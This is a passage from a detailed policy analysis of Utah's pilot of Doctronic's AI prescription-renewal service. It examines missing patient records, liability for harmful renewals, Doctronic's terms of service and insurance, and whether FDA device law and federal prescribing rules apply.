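| Bad reactions to drugs | The patient's account | Reactions that a clinician recorded, even after one dose |
| The doctor's plans and concerns | Nothing | Planned tests, or a suspicion that the patient is skipping doses |

Some of these gaps are more dangerous than others. A patient on an antidepressant might not tell a chatbot about a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and antidepressants can trigger mania in people with that condition. A missing cholesterol result, by contrast, would rarely make a statin renewal dangerous.

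A pharmacy record can show whether the patient collected a drug and what several unconnected doctors prescribed, both of which a single clinic's EHR may miss. Doctors can often use both records together, because many EHR systems connect to Surescripts.

### A renewal that a blood test would stop

Suppose a man in Price has taken metformin for diabetes for six years. His yearly blood test shows that his kidney function has fallen to 26, on a scale where 90 or more is normal. Under the US label, patients below 30 should not take metformin, because the drug can build up and cause lactic acidosis, a life-threatening excess of acid in the blood. His doctor notes in the EHR that the man should stop taking it and leaves him a voicemail, which he never hears.

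He feels well, runs out of tablets and goes to Doctronic. The label on his bottle matches the latest metformin prescription in Surescripts. He tells the chatbot that he has no side effects or new conditions, and that he has had his blood test. As far as he knows, this is all true, and none of it suggests a reason to refuse. A doctor who opened his EHR would see the blood test result and not renew the drug.

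Doctronic's check for a newer prescription may not catch a drug that a doctor has stopped. Doctors usually write a new prescription when they change a dose, and the system can find it, but stopping a drug may leave no new entry. The Office acknowledged the danger that a prescription can remain "nominally active" in pharmacy data after a doctor has discontinued the drug.

### How much other prescribers know

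The Office argued against requiring EHRs because many Americans already get renewals from somebody who hasn't read their EHR, and it gave four examples. It did not argue that a pharmacy record is as good as an EHR.

**Emergency departments and urgent care.** By 2021, about 96% of general hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified EHR systems, but those systems often don't exchange records, so emergency clinicians may rely on Surescripts or the patient's memory. One of the Office's sources for this, a study of emergency departments by Benjamin Geisler and colleagues, dates from 2010, when far fewer departments had electronic records.

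In a busy doctor's office, a covering clinician may work through a queue of renewal requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests. The Office conceded that precise national data on how closely clinicians look "are limited". It also described these queues as a recognised contributor to medication errors, which makes them a poor standard for a new service to meet.

Pharmacists in Utah and most other states can give emergency refills based on the dispensing history. According to the Office, only Arizona and Oklahoma restrict this to declared emergencies. Several states call their emergency refill laws Kevin's Law, after Kevin Houdeshell, an Ohio man who died after he couldn't renew his insulin prescription over a holiday.

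**Telehealth companies.** Their doctors renew long-term medicines for people they have never met, usually without records from earlier providers.

The Office concluded from these examples that an EHR requirement would hold AI to "a standard not currently met by several conventional channels". This is a reasonable argument about fairness to Doctronic, but it doesn't show that renewing without an EHR is safe. If the existing channels harm patients by missing information, an AI that matches them will do the same.

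It is also practical to expect more of software than of doctors, who skip the chart mainly because they don't have time to read it. Getting the record is the difficult part for Doctronic. Once the record is available, a computer can search it for one kidney result in seconds, even if it is long, so checking it takes Doctronic much less time than it takes a doctor with forty requests waiting.

### The Office's objection to its own argument

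The Office recognised that its comparisons were "not a complete defense of the Doctronic model". Emergency doctors can examine the patient, measure vital signs and watch how the person behaves, and they often prescribe only a short course. A local pharmacist talks to patients in person and may remember them. In Drug Topics (2026), the pharmacy professor David Nau added that pharmacists know what other medicines a patient is being given.

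Doctronic renews long-term treatments, where missing information also matters most, as the Office wrote, because the patient's kidneys, blood pressure or mood may have changed and the drug or dose may no longer be suitable. The man in Price would be at some risk after an emergency refill too, but that refill is meant to last only until he can reach a prescriber, whereas Doctronic can supply 90 days and then renew again.

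Telehealth is the closest of the four comparisons, since the doctor usually has neither an old record nor a way to examine the patient. But the Office's source for it contains little about renewals. Lori Uscher-Pines and colleagues (2016) compared the telehealth company Teladoc with ordinary doctors' offices on the treatment of sore throats, bronchitis and back pain. Teladoc's doctors ordered fewer diagnostic tests and prescribed unnecessary antibiotics for bronchitis more often, but did about as well on back pain. If anything, these results are a reason to be cautious about treating telehealth as the standard.

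### How carefully people review renewals

Research on laboratory monitoring gives the Office's general point better support. Marsha Raebel and colleagues (2005) studied patients at ten US health maintenance organisations who were starting drugs for which a baseline blood test is recommended. In 39% of cases, the patient did not get the test. The study is two decades old and covers new prescriptions rather than renewals, but it suggests that patients with a regular source of care often miss the checks that critics want from Doctronic.

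The refill protocol is a closer human equivalent to Doctronic's system. Many clinics let nurses or pharmacists renew long-term medicines under written rules, for example if the patient has seen a doctor in the past year and the relevant tests are up to date. These staff apply standard criteria to routine requests, as the AI does, but unlike the AI they can normally see the clinic's own chart.

The Office did not discuss refill protocols in its memorandum or give an error rate for any of the four channels it discussed. Utah could compare the risks by having independent doctors review the full records behind a sample of ordinary renewals and a sample of Doctronic's, then counting how many of each the doctors would have refused.

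### Three options for patient records

The Office considered three policies:

- **Option A, a requirement.** Doctronic could renew a drug only if it retrieved the patient's EHR from another provider, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment on their first or second visit to the platform. After the appointment, Doctronic would keep an EHR of its own for that patient.
- **Option B, encouragement.** Doctronic would have to recommend the same two steps on the first or second visit. A patient could decline both and still get a renewal, but Doctronic would record why, for example because they had no previous doctor or wanted to protect their privacy.
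- **Option C, no change.** The pilot would continue on its existing terms.

Retrieval would go through a network that lets separate record systems exchange files. The Office's example was networks operating under TEFCA, a federally backed set of common rules for such exchanges.

The Office rejected Option C because it would neither narrow the information gap nor show why records are hard to obtain. Its main objection to Option A was that a requirement would exclude people whose records Doctronic can't reach, and it cited the estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But Option A lets those people qualify through the free video appointment with a doctor, so it would exclude only patients who have no retrievable record and also refuse the appointment. That group is probably much smaller than 22.1%, though the appointment would still take patients' time and cost Doctronic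 money.

Option A also protects patients less than it seems to. If a patient chose the appointment, their new Doctronic record would contain no test results unless the doctor ordered tests or obtained earlier results from elsewhere. The man in Price might tell the video doctor exactly what he told the chatbot. A careful doctor would probably ask what his kidney result was, which is some improvement, but Option A doesn't require the doctor to ask.

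The Office recommended Option B for three reasons. It thought Option A would add little safety, because the drug list already left out the medicines for which an EHR matters most and because a physician reviews every renewal in Phase One. It considered the information available under Option B comparable to that available through several conventional channels. And it expected the value of the pilot's data to outweigh the remaining risks.

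### Whether the reasoning holds after Phase One

The argument from the drug list was weak from the start, because the list the Utah Department of Commerce published with the contract includes several drugs that need regular laboratory tests.

Physician review is a better safeguard, but it only partly substitutes for a record. In Phase One, the reviewing physician can hold the metformin renewal and ask for the kidney result. Doctronic's physicians have asked for laboratory results in other cases. But the physician has to think to ask, because the patient's answers contain no warning.

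That protection ends when orders go out before anyone reviews them. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month of Phase Three and performs as it did in the first five months. A first physician would have wanted more information about 90 of them, and a second physician would not have been satisfied with 30 of those either. Physicians reviewing a 5% to 10% sample would read five to nine of the 90, including two or three of the 30, after the orders had reached the pharmacy. The AI would stop some other cases itself. TechTarget reports that it has escalated requests because the patient needed new laboratory work.

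So the Office's first reason fails in Phase Three, and the Office would need to make the decision again before then. The comparison with other channels doesn't depend on the phase, but the Office's own objection about long-term treatment applies to that comparison in every phase.

The argument from data is more promising than the Office's plan for collecting it. Patients' reasons for declining to share their EHR would show why records don't move between providers, which is useful for health policy, but not whether a missing record had led to a wrong renewal. For patients who agree to share, Doctronic could have the AI decide from the pharmacy record first, then have a physician read the EHR and note whether the decision should change. These patients may differ from those who refuse, but even a few hundred cases would give Utah a first estimate of how often the EHR would change a renewal decision.

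Utah could also require specific facts for specific drugs, whether or not it requires a whole EHR. The Office proposed this in the same memorandum when it called for laboratory results on file for three blood thinners and a diuretic. The same rule could cover a kidney result for metformin, a potassium result for spironolactone and a thyroid result for levothyroxine. Patients who couldn't share their whole record could upload the one result, much as they already photograph the bottle. Doctronic promised in the contract to process only the "minimum necessary" health information, and collecting one result would fit that promise better than retrieving an entire medical history.

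The American College of Physicians would want more than a pharmacy record. In its June letter, it said a renewal may require laboratory monitoring and consideration of other illnesses, whether patients take the drug as prescribed, and changes in their treatment goals. Somebody has to ask patients about their goals, because a test result can't show them. A patient of 88, for example, may no longer want a tablet whose benefits take years to appear.

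### What Utah adopted

The State of Utah's slides for the Medical Board describe the record requirements only as "Improved EHR and continuity of care requirements". The slides are undated, but they closely match the board's minutes of Zach Boyd's presentation on 18 June. A Surescripts representative attended as a guest that day, but the minutes record no comment from him.

The wording suggests that the state adopted some version of Option B, but the Office does not seem to have published the new terms. "Requirements" could mean that Doctronic must recommend sharing records, as the Office proposed, or that patients must do something before getting a renewal. "Continuity of care" might refer to the free appointment, or to keeping a patient's regular doctor informed. It is also unclear what the AI does with an EHR. The Office proposed that Doctronic ask for the record, but did not specify which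 results the AI must check or which should stop a renewal.

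## Who answers for a harmful renewal

Suppose a Utah woman has taken apixaban, a blood thinner, for three years because her irregular heartbeat could cause a stroke. She has run out of refills and has an undiagnosed stomach ulcer. When Doctronic's chatbot asks about signs of bleeding, she says her stools have been very dark for a week and that it must be her iron tablets. Iron does darken stools, but so does blood from an ulcer. The AI accepts her explanation and renews the drug. Twelve days later the ulcer bleeds badly, and she spends a week in hospital.

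A careful doctor would have found the cause of the patient's symptoms before renewing her apixaban. If she had had no symptoms, the same doctor might also have renewed it, and the patient would probably have no claim against anyone.

### Malpractice and product liability

Her lawyer could try two kinds of claim. For malpractice, she would have to prove that a professional owed her a duty, fell below the standard of care and injured her as a result. The standard of care is what a reasonably careful clinician would have done, and another clinician usually has to testify about it. For product liability, she would have to prove that a defect made a product unreasonably dangerous and injured her. In principle, she could win without showing that anyone was careless.

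Malpractice looks like the natural claim for a patient harmed by a renewal, but a court would have to decide that a company whose software does a doctor's job owes a doctor's duty. The patient can't sue the AI, which is not a legal person and owns nothing, and Doctronic is a technology company, not a doctor. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, lists as its first legal concern that the system makes clinical judgements reserved for licensed professionals. The patient's lawyer could also cite Utah's agreement, which holds the AI to the same standards of practice as traditional care.

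Law professor Michelle Mello thinks it is unclear whether Doctronic has the same responsibility that a doctor normally has when signing a prescription. According to Stanford Law School, she said in June that courts hadn't worked this out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

Product liability claims face a different difficulty, because courts have often treated software as a service or as information, which would rule them out. That is changing. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot go ahead. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Martin Hilbert, who studies digital information at the University of California, Davis, sees courts around the country concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

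The teacher would still have to identify the defect. A language model may respond differently to the same answer on different days, so one bad renewal doesn't prove a bad design. Lawyers often prove a design defect by pointing to a safer design that was feasible. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed one in its May memorandum, under which any sign of bleeding should send an apixaban request to a physician. If Doctronic had not built that rule into the system, the teacher's lawyer could ask why. But she might need the version of the software that handled her request, and the contract doesn't expressly require Doctronic to keep old versions.

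Doctronic could dispute the cause of her injury under either claim. Stopping apixaban can lead to a stroke, so a doctor might have kept her on it while ordering tests, and the ulcer might have bled anyway.

The Cicero Institute's model state bill would settle whether the company owes the patient a duty. According to the physician Azra Bihorac's essay *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), the September 2026 version would recognize a provider–patient relationship when an AI service treats someone who relies on it. The bill would also cap what patients could recover from sandbox companies for harms such as pain and suffering.

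### How the answer changes with the phase

| Phase | Who read her answer before the pharmacist filled the order | Her strongest claim | Whom the Division could discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A physician, who approved the renewal | Malpractice, against that physician | That physician |
| Two | Nobody, though a physician reads it later | Against Doctronic, and against the physician if the review came in time to help her | The reviewing physician, if the review was careless |
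| Three | Nobody, and probably no physician ever will | Against Doctronic, and perhaps the named prescriber | Perhaps nobody at Doctronic |

In Phase One, this would be a fairly ordinary malpractice case, because a physician read that a patient on a blood thinner had very dark stools and approved the order anyway. The AI's recommendation would be a weak defense. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence, so the patient might also be able to sue the medical practice that employs the physician.

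Doctronic could argue that the decision was the physician's. A similar argument worked in an Alabama wrongful death case over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim reports that the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

In Phase Two, liability could depend on how soon a physician reviewed the renewal. A physician who read her answer on the third day would have had time to phone her and stop the drug, and could be liable for doing nothing. If the review came on the fifteenth day, she would already have been in hospital. Her lawyer could blame Doctronic for the delay, but the contract sets no deadline for these reviews.

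In Phase Three, there is at least a 90% chance that no physician would read her case. If none did, the Alabama argument would be much weaker, because no doctor would have made a decision about her. She could also sue the named prescriber, who may never have heard of her. That doctor would probably reply that Utah had allowed the arrangement. She could argue that signing orders without seeing them was careless, or that the doctor had set poor rules for the AI. Utah's waiver wouldn't decide the lawsuit, so the doctor could lose it over conduct that the Division has promised not to punish.

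The AMA's own test, set out in October, would assign responsibility by "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm", according to Nonalgorithmic. By that test, the physician who approved the order in Phase One should answer for a harmful renewal. In Phase Three, the named prescriber has only nominal authority, while Doctronic has the patient's answers and controls the system, so the company should bear most of the responsibility.

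In November, the AMA also called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI they used as intended injures patients. Doctors have an obvious interest in such a law. It could also leave the teacher worse off, because a named prescriber in Phase Three who doesn't look at her case is using the system as intended. She would then have only her unsettled claims against the company. The AMA partly addresses this by asking legislators to require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance.

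The pharmacist is a less likely defendant. The "corresponding responsibility" that Quarles asks about comes from the federal rule on controlled substances, which the pilot excludes, but pharmacists also owe patients ordinary care. The pharmacist in Vernal would see the usual drug at the usual dose, marked as an AI renewal, and nothing about dark stools. Filling the order was probably reasonable, unless the patient had mentioned the symptom at the counter or was buying ibuprofen. Even so, the pharmacist has less protection from discipline than the named prescriber. The Division's promise covers only clinicians who work for Doctronic, so in Phase Three the only licensed person to handle the order could be a pharmacist without a waiver.

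A patient harmed by a renewal would almost certainly recover nothing from the state. Utah disclaims responsibility for losses from the sandbox, and it is generally immune from lawsuits over decisions to grant permits and similar authorisations.

Utah juries divide fault by percentage, and each defendant normally pays only its own share. Doctronic would therefore gain by blaming the physician, and the physician would gain by blaming the software. Both would gain by blaming the teacher for explaining away her symptom.

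### Doctronic's terms of service

Until at least May 2026, Doctronic's terms could have made the teacher's claim much harder. In its memorandum that month, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to a section in which the company wrote that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". In the same section, Doctronic denied any doctor–patient relationship and any liability for harm from delayed care, and capped damages at $200 or the last six months' fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, her limit would have been $200.

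The Office thought these terms were inconsistent with the pilot, because Doctronic was "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure" in ordinary practice. It feared that a court might read the terms as limiting the company's duty of care. Courts often refuse to enforce such waivers against patients, but a patient who believed the waiver might never have called a lawyer. The Office published its objections about five months after the service opened, and patients had been agreeing to the terms in the meantime.

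Doctronic has since rewritten them. The undated current version, Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, adopts most of what the Office proposed.

| What the Office proposed | Doctronic's current terms for Utah renewals |
|---|---|
| Remove the denial of malpractice liability and do not replace it | The denial is gone |
| Delete the denial of a doctor–patient relationship | The patient has a relationship with the named physician, and each renewal is that physician's practice of medicine |
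| Lift the damages cap | The $200 cap no longer applies, but the company's liability cannot exceed the limits of its insurance |
| Revise related disclaimers, including one about relying on the service without a physician's review | These now apply only to the free chatbot |

This is a large improvement for patients, but the new wording directs malpractice claims towards the doctor. The Office had described Doctronic as exercising clinical judgement through its AI. The new terms assign that judgement to the named physician, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal". Doctronic could use this to make the Alabama argument even in Phase Three, when no doctor had decided anything. Doctronic's *The Terms of Service*, which appears to be an earlier revision, described renewals as under the physician's "supervision". The current version drops that word, which is more accurate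 for Phase Three but makes it harder to see why the renewal is the physician's work.

Doctronic's terms imply that claims against the company are possible, because they excuse patients from covering its costs in claims over errors in the renewal process or "negligent design or operation of the Company's technology". Patients who knowingly gave false or materially incomplete information are not excused. The teacher told the truth as she understood it, but a patient who hid a bleeding ulcer to get the drug might have to pay some of Doctronic's legal costs.

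Doctronic still excludes "consequential" damages for all its services, as far as the law allows. Its lawyers might argue that these include lost earnings.

The Office did not object to the arbitration clause, which remains. Unless the teacher opted out in writing within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms, a private arbitrator would decide her claim against Doctronic without a jury, and she could not join a class action. The clause covers disputes with the company, so she might have to sue the physician separately in court. Arbitration is usually private, so several patients could bring claims without producing any of the court rulings that Mello says are missing.

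### What is known about the insurance

Doctronic has claimed since January that it has malpractice insurance covering the AI itself. Fortune reported the claim two days after Utah announced the pilot. In October, Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, cited the insurance as a possible sign that technology companies will accept some shared liability. He also said Utah was considering shared liability, according to *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). Neither Anderson nor Utah seems to have published details of what that would mean.

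Reports of the insurance seem to rely on Doctronic's own statements. The company does not appear to have published the policy, the insurer's name, the amount of cover or the exclusions. Its current terms refer to "professional and technology liability insurance" without figures. Sheppard Mullin mentions the pilot's "contractual malpractice coverage for AI decisions", but Utah's contract doesn't require any insurance, only that Doctronic have the financial resources to run the service responsibly.

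Doctronic's insurance policy can't ensure that the AI has to meet the same legal standard as a doctor, although Fortune reported that it does. An insurer pays what its customer owes, and a court or arbitrator decides how much that is. When Doctronic's terms denied malpractice liability and limited damages to $200, the company was asking patients to give up most of what the policy might have paid them.

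The amount of coverage matters more now that it also limits what patients can recover. Doctors' policies commonly pay up to $1 million for one claim and $3 million for all claims in a year. If Doctronic's policy had those limits and a faulty update caused the AI to ignore signs of bleeding in 20 patients, they would share $3 million, or $150,000 each, and possibly less after legal costs.

Many malpractice policies also cover only claims that patients make while the policy is in force. If the pilot ended and Doctronic let its policy lapse, no insurance might cover a patient who claimed a year later, and Doctronic could argue that its liability was limited to zero. Utah could prevent this by requiring minimum cover that continued for some years after the pilot.

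Insurers are still deciding what coverage to offer. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, said in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025) that some were adding special coverage for practices that rely heavily on AI tools.

### Discipline without a licence

Compensating the teacher would not protect the next patient. When a doctor makes a dangerous mistake, the Division can investigate and, if necessary, restrict, suspend or revoke their licence. Doctronic's AI has no licence, so the nearest equivalent is the Office's power to end the agreement.

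In some ways this power is stronger than a suspension, because the Office needs no hearing and can end permission for every copy of the system at once. But patients whom the service treats well would lose access too, so officials might hesitate to use it over one bad case. They could instead require new safeguards, such as sending every apixaban request to a physician until Doctronic corrects the fault.

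Software is harder to hold to account than a physician, whose licence binds a person who can be "examined, disciplined and asked to explain a choice", as Nonalgorithmic puts it. Doctronic's logs should show what the patient typed and what the AI did next, but a language model's later explanation may not be the real cause of its decision. In Phase Three, the doctor named on the order may know nothing about it.

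Doctronic's terms may have weakened that doctor's protection from discipline. The company describes the AI as authorising renewals under the named physician's protocol, but the Division's waiver covers only clinicians whose sole role is to be named on the order. A physician who wrote or approved the rules for apixaban has done more than that, so the Division could argue that the waiver doesn't apply. It would then have someone to question about why dark stools did not stop the renewal.

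State boards also report serious disciplinary actions against doctors to a national database, which boards in other states can check before they license the same doctor. There is no comparable register for medical AI. If Utah ended the pilot after several bleeding cases, officials in another state might have to find out from the press, Utah or Doctronic.

Proposals to license AI differ on what a regulator could revoke. The AMA would authorise a system for a defined clinical task, so a regulator could stop it from renewing blood thinners but let it continue renewing allergy tablets. Cicero would license the company, which could face fines or lose its licence. The physician the company named as medical director would not automatically be liable for the AI's decisions. A company would fear losing its licence more than losing permission to renew one group of drugs, but a regulator would be slower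 to revoke the licence.

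## Whether federal law allows it, and what federal agencies have done

Utah could set aside its own licensing rules because states decide who may practise medicine. But the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include some software. Dinsmore therefore warned that the pilot raises compliance concerns that Utah's permission doesn't settle.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology in October that a state sandbox can waive state requirements "but not federal ones". She was talking about Utah's later acne pilot, but her questions also apply to Doctronic. The first is whether the system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before patients used it. The second is whether federal law allows an AI tool to prescribe or reserves that for licensed humans. The contract makes Doctronic responsible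 for obtaining any federal permission.

### Medical practice or medical device

Doctronic responds that its AI practises medicine, which the states regulate. Utah takes the same view, according to Bressman. The libertarian magazine Reason agrees, and its article *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) attributes the FDA's inaction largely to its lack of authority over "the actual practice of medicine".

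The health technology reporter Mario Aguilar asked more than a dozen executives, legal scholars and policy experts whether federal law allows this. He concluded that the question was much less clear-cut than Doctronic suggested, and that the company might be planning to market a device without authorisation (Aguilar (2026), in *AI doctors are coming. Should FDA make sure they're safe?*). By March, several experts had told him that a bot that renews prescriptions by itself is most likely a device (Aguilar (2026), in *Buzzy AI doctor startup raises funds, will meet FDA*), but Doctronic disagreed.

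Federal law bars the FDA from interfering when a practitioner prescribes or uses a legally marketed device for a patient. This protects only the practitioner's choices about such devices. A radiologist can use a scanner as they see fit, for example, but its maker still needs the FDA's permission to sell it. So even if renewing a prescription is medical practice, the software that decides on the renewal could still be a device.

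Doctronic could reply that it runs a clinic and isn't selling software to anyone in Utah. Its physicians set the protocol, and the AI applies it. A clinic doesn't ask the FDA to review a renewal checklist it writes for its nurses. This is probably the company's best argument, but it gets weaker once hospital systems and insurers start using the software, as Doctronic plans.

### The FDA's test for decision-support software

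On 6 January 2026, the day Utah announced the pilot, the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment. It reissued the document with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains an exclusion in the 21st Century Cures Act, under which such software is not a device if it meets all four criteria below. The guidance binds neither the FDA nor companies, but it is the best evidence of how the agency reads the law.

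| To escape device regulation, the software must | Doctronic in Phase One | Doctronic in Phases Two and Three |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and sensors | Probably meets this | Probably meets this |
| Work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines | Meets this | Meets this |
| Support or give recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing their judgement | Arguably meets this, because a physician decides | Fails, because the AI authorises the order first |
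| Let the professional review the basis for the recommendation independently | Depends on what the physician sees and knows about the system | Fails, because no physician reviews the case before the order goes out |

The photograph of the pill bottle complicates this slightly, because the FDA counts a picture as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if it was not taken for one. But the FDA's examples are mostly scans and pictures of the body or of tissue, and reading the print on a label is more like reading a document.

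Phase One resembles several uses of software to which the FDA does not apply its device rules. One of the agency's examples is software that suggests a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider. Under the revised guidance, the agency also will not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. That could help Doctronic, whose system usually gives the physician a single recommendation to renew the prescription.

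The fourth criterion is harder to meet, even in Phase One. The FDA recommends telling clinicians in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm, what data it relied on, and which information about the patient is missing. Doctronic may give its reviewers all of this, but it hasn't published it. The agency also considers how automated the software is because of automation bias, which Robert Steinbrook feared among Doctronic's reviewers.

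It is difficult to see how the exclusion could apply after Phase One. Doctronic might argue that the pharmacist is the user, since the FDA's definition of a health care professional includes pharmacists, but the pharmacist receives an order to fill without the patient's answers or the reasoning behind the decision. If the patient is the user, the guidance is even less helpful to Doctronic. It says that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers does "meet the definition of a device", and one of the FDA's examples is a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose. Bressman also concluded that the AI, as Utah uses it, is a device under the FDA's guidance.

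The FDA can also judge the parts of a product separately. Device law could cover the decision to renew a prescription but not a warning to a physician about a drug interaction. Even when software is a device, the FDA chooses not to enforce some requirements if it considers the software low risk.

Commentators disagree about how much the January revision changed. Goodman and Morgan expected many generative AI tools, including some that take medical histories, to reach clinics without the FDA vetting they would probably have needed before. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington found no "fundamental deregulatory shift" and noted that the FDA had kept many of its existing policies. Both views can be right for Doctronic, because the revision makes it easier to defend an AI that advises a doctor but does little for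 one that acts before a doctor has reviewed its decision.

### The chatbot-like device that the FDA has cleared

In July, an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. However, on 23 December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a diabetes app that patients can talk to by voice or text. The company announced the clearance only in June 2026 and describes the app as the first medical-device software with a patient-facing large language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*.

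According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician using UpDoc sets a plan for each patient that specifies the insulin type, starting and maximum doses, blood glucose targets and rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms, and the software works out the next instruction from the plan. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that a fixed algorithm calculates the dose and the language model only handles the conversation. This may be why the FDA doesn't count UpDoc as an authorised chatbot.

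UpDoc used the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It compared its device with d-Nav, an older system for guiding insulin doses. The FDA's summary lists usability tests and software documentation but no clinical studies. FDA review can therefore be much less demanding than the trials that Bressman and others want for AI prescribers.

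Doctronic would probably find it harder. There is no obvious device on the market that decides whether to renew about 190 different drugs, so the company might need the De Novo route, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, or full premarket approval. Unlike UpDoc's physicians, Doctronic's also don't write a plan for each patient. In the later phases, a general protocol would replace the physician's decision about each patient.

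The FDA also approved UpDoc's plan for future changes in advance. The company may add languages, connect new glucose monitors or update its list of insulins without a new application each time, as long as the software passes every automated test and its core clinical decision-making stays the same. Doctronic wants to "tune" its system to approve more renewals, which would be unlikely to fit a plan like UpDoc's because it changes the clinical decision itself.

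### Who is a "practitioner licensed by law"?

Even if the FDA cleared Doctronic's software, federal law would still restrict who can prescribe certain drugs. Section 353(b) of title 21 of the U.S. Code covers drugs that are unsafe to use except under the supervision of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", and drugs that the FDA has approved only for use under such supervision. A pharmacist may dispense them only on that practitioner's written or oral prescription, or as a refill that the prescriber authorised. The rule covers lisinopril and apixaban. Utah's list also includes melatonin and vitamin E, which the rule doesn't cover because they don't need a prescription.

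Federal law treats a prescription drug as "misbranded" if a pharmacist dispenses it without a valid prescription, even if its label is accurate. Misbranding a drug held for sale, or causing someone else to, is an offence that doesn't require proof of intent. So if an AI renewal isn't a valid prescription, Doctronic and the pharmacist could both be liable, and Utah's waiver doesn't protect them from federal law.

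In Phase One, there is little difficulty, because a licensed physician approves each order. After that, Doctronic could make two arguments.

The first argument is that the AI itself is licensed by law. Federal law leaves licensing to the states, and Utah has given the AI permission to authorise renewals. But permission under a sandbox contract is an unusual kind of licence, particularly because, under Utah's own statute, companies should not expect to get a licence by taking part.

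The second argument, that the named physician is the prescriber, is stronger, and Doctronic's terms of service already take that position. The federal rule doesn't expressly require a prescriber to read every case, and many clinics let nurses renew drugs under a doctor's written protocol. But the statute uses the word "supervision", which Doctronic removed from its terms. A court would have to decide whether a doctor can supervise the use of a drug by a patient they have never heard of, through software that nobody has licensed.

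Emergency refills give Doctronic's legal position some support. Most states let pharmacists supply them without the prescriber's authorisation, although the federal rule, read literally, does not. Federal authorities seem to tolerate some departures from the text when a state has considered them. But accepting routine renewals by software would go further than tolerating a 30-day supply from a licensed pharmacist.

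### What the FDA's silence is worth

In April, Bressman wrote that the FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot and that Doctronic said it had not been in touch with the agency. Doctronic had told Aguilar a few weeks earlier that it was preparing for an introductory meeting. By July, executives at the company, whose product depends on a regulatory waiver, wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," Adam Oskowitz said.

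The FDA's spokesperson said the agency was committed to "encouraging medical innovation" while keeping safety central. The Associated Press described the FDA's approach as hands-off, "at least under the current administration". KUER's summary of the story went a little further, saying the FDA "has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene". None of these accounts quotes a decision about Doctronic. The company has no public letter from the FDA classifying its software as outside device law or promising not to enforce that law.

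A later administration could disagree. The usual time limit for prosecuting federal crimes is five years, so in theory prosecutors could still act in 2031 on a renewal from 2026. A prosecution over careful renewals that harmed nobody seems very unlikely. A warning letter or a demand that Doctronic apply for clearance seems more likely, and either could stop the service in every state at once.

As long as the FDA takes no action, courts may never rule on these questions. The federal government enforces the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and patients can't sue under it. A patient harmed by a renewal might use the lack of FDA review as evidence that Doctronic was careless, but a court could decide that case without ruling on whether the software is a device.

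Daniel Aaron, the University of Utah law professor who wants the pilot redesigned, told the Associated Press that companies may gain in the short term by letting the technology "go beyond the evidence", but risk losing public trust and provoking a backlash. That concern applies even if Doctronic is right about the law.

### The federal push for clinical AI

The FDA's restraint fits the policy of its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS). On 19 December 2025, HHS (2025) announced that it would use regulation, reimbursement and research to get more AI into clinical care. Its *Request for Information* (2025) asked for public comment on how the department could "accelerate the adoption and use" of AI in clinical care. HHS wanted a "forward-leaning, industry-supportive, and secure" approach, according to Rosenstein's *HHS Requests Information on Accelerating the Adoption of AI for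 Clinical Care*. Comments closed on 23 February 2026.

A request for comments doesn't change any rules, and HHS doesn't seem to have announced any rule for AI prescribers from this one. HHS did ask about the right things, since Doctronic would benefit from a clearer line between devices and medical practice, and from a way for insurers to pay for care that no clinician delivers in person.

In December 2025, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, announced ACCESS, a ten-year test due to begin in July 2026. Under ACCESS, it will pay organisations for improving the health of patients with chronic conditions, including high blood pressure and diabetes, through technology-supported care. A company like Doctronic might therefore earn far more from managing such patients than from $4 renewals, but Medicare payment for a service doesn't authorise software to prescribe.

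The FDA attached a pilot called TEMPO to ACCESS. It planned to let selected makers of digital health devices supply them to ACCESS patients without the usual premarket authorisation while collecting data on the results. This is close to what Utah is doing, but in TEMPO the FDA chooses the products and knows they are devices. An AI prescriber in TEMPO would be in a much stronger position under device law than Doctronic is now. The licensed-practitioner rule would still apply, because it comes from a statute about drugs.

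The federal government is also funding research on AI agents that treat patients. In January 2026, the health research agency ARPA-H launched ADVOCATE, a programme to develop agents for people with serious heart disease, with FDA authorisation as one of its goals. ARPA-H thus expects the developers it funds to take a clinical agent through the FDA, but the FDA has let Doctronic's agent run without review, even though both agencies are part of HHS.

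### Two bills in Congress

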